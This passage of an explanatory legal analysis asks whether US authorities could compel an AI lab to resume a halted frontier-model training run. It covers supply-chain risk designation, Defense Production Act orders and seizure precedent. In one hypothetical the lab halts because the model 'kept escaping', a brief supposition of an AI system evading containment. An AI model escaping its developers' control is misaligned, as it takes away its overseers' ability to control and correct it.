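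In early 2026, the Defense Department took a stronger measure, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk during their dispute over military uses of its AI. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said the department had threatened to use both this designation and the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic dropped its conditions. The relevant statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system, and lets the department exclude a supplier from certain purchases for national security systems. Delaying a model's training is not sabotage, so the statute seems a poor fit for a halt. Even a valid designation would only take customers away from the company, including military contractors who might stop using its models as a precaution, and would not let the department order anyone to train a model.

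#### Defense Production Act orders

The Defense Production Act comes closest to such a power. Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before others. It applies to anyone he finds "capable of their performance". Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 or jailed for up to a year. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so officials would first have to check that this one was in force.

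An order for access to an existing model would be fairly conventional, because the company already sells that. An order to train a new one would be harder to defend. Commerce's regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and give it some room to refuse if it makes the item only for its own use. The company could argue that it sells access to finished models and does not train frontier models to order. The government could answer that training is a service the company is plainly able to perform, and that the company has built special versions of its models for agencies. A court might accept either argument.

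The order would also have to specify what the lab must deliver. The government can order 500 standard generators and count them when they arrive, but it would struggle to specify a model that nobody has built, at a level of ability that the developer cannot guarantee. If the lab had stopped because the model kept escaping, the government would also have to choose between ordering a safe model, which the lab says it cannot yet make, and an unsafe one.

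The same section lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials might use this to give the halting lab's idle computers to the Pentagon or to another developer. That would respond to the China objection more directly than an order to resume, since a willing developer could use the chips. The lab would also lose much more by halting, since it might be without the computers for longer than the 60 days it had planned to leave them idle.

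#### Seizure

If a company refused to cooperate, officials might want to take over the work themselves. President Harry Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The strike would have cut steel production across the country in wartime, which is far more damaging than a pause at one AI lab.

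Congress has authorised seizure in narrower cases. Under a 1948 statute, the president can take over a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for "articles or materials" that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces. It is unclear whether a model's weights would count as an article, and a general-purpose model built mainly for the public would not easily fit the armed-forces requirement.

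Even with lawful control of the computers, the government could not train a frontier model without the engineers who know how to run the training and fix it when it fails. Section 101 expressly excludes contracts of employment, so the president could not use it to make them stay. If they had stopped training because they believed the model was dangerous, many might resign.
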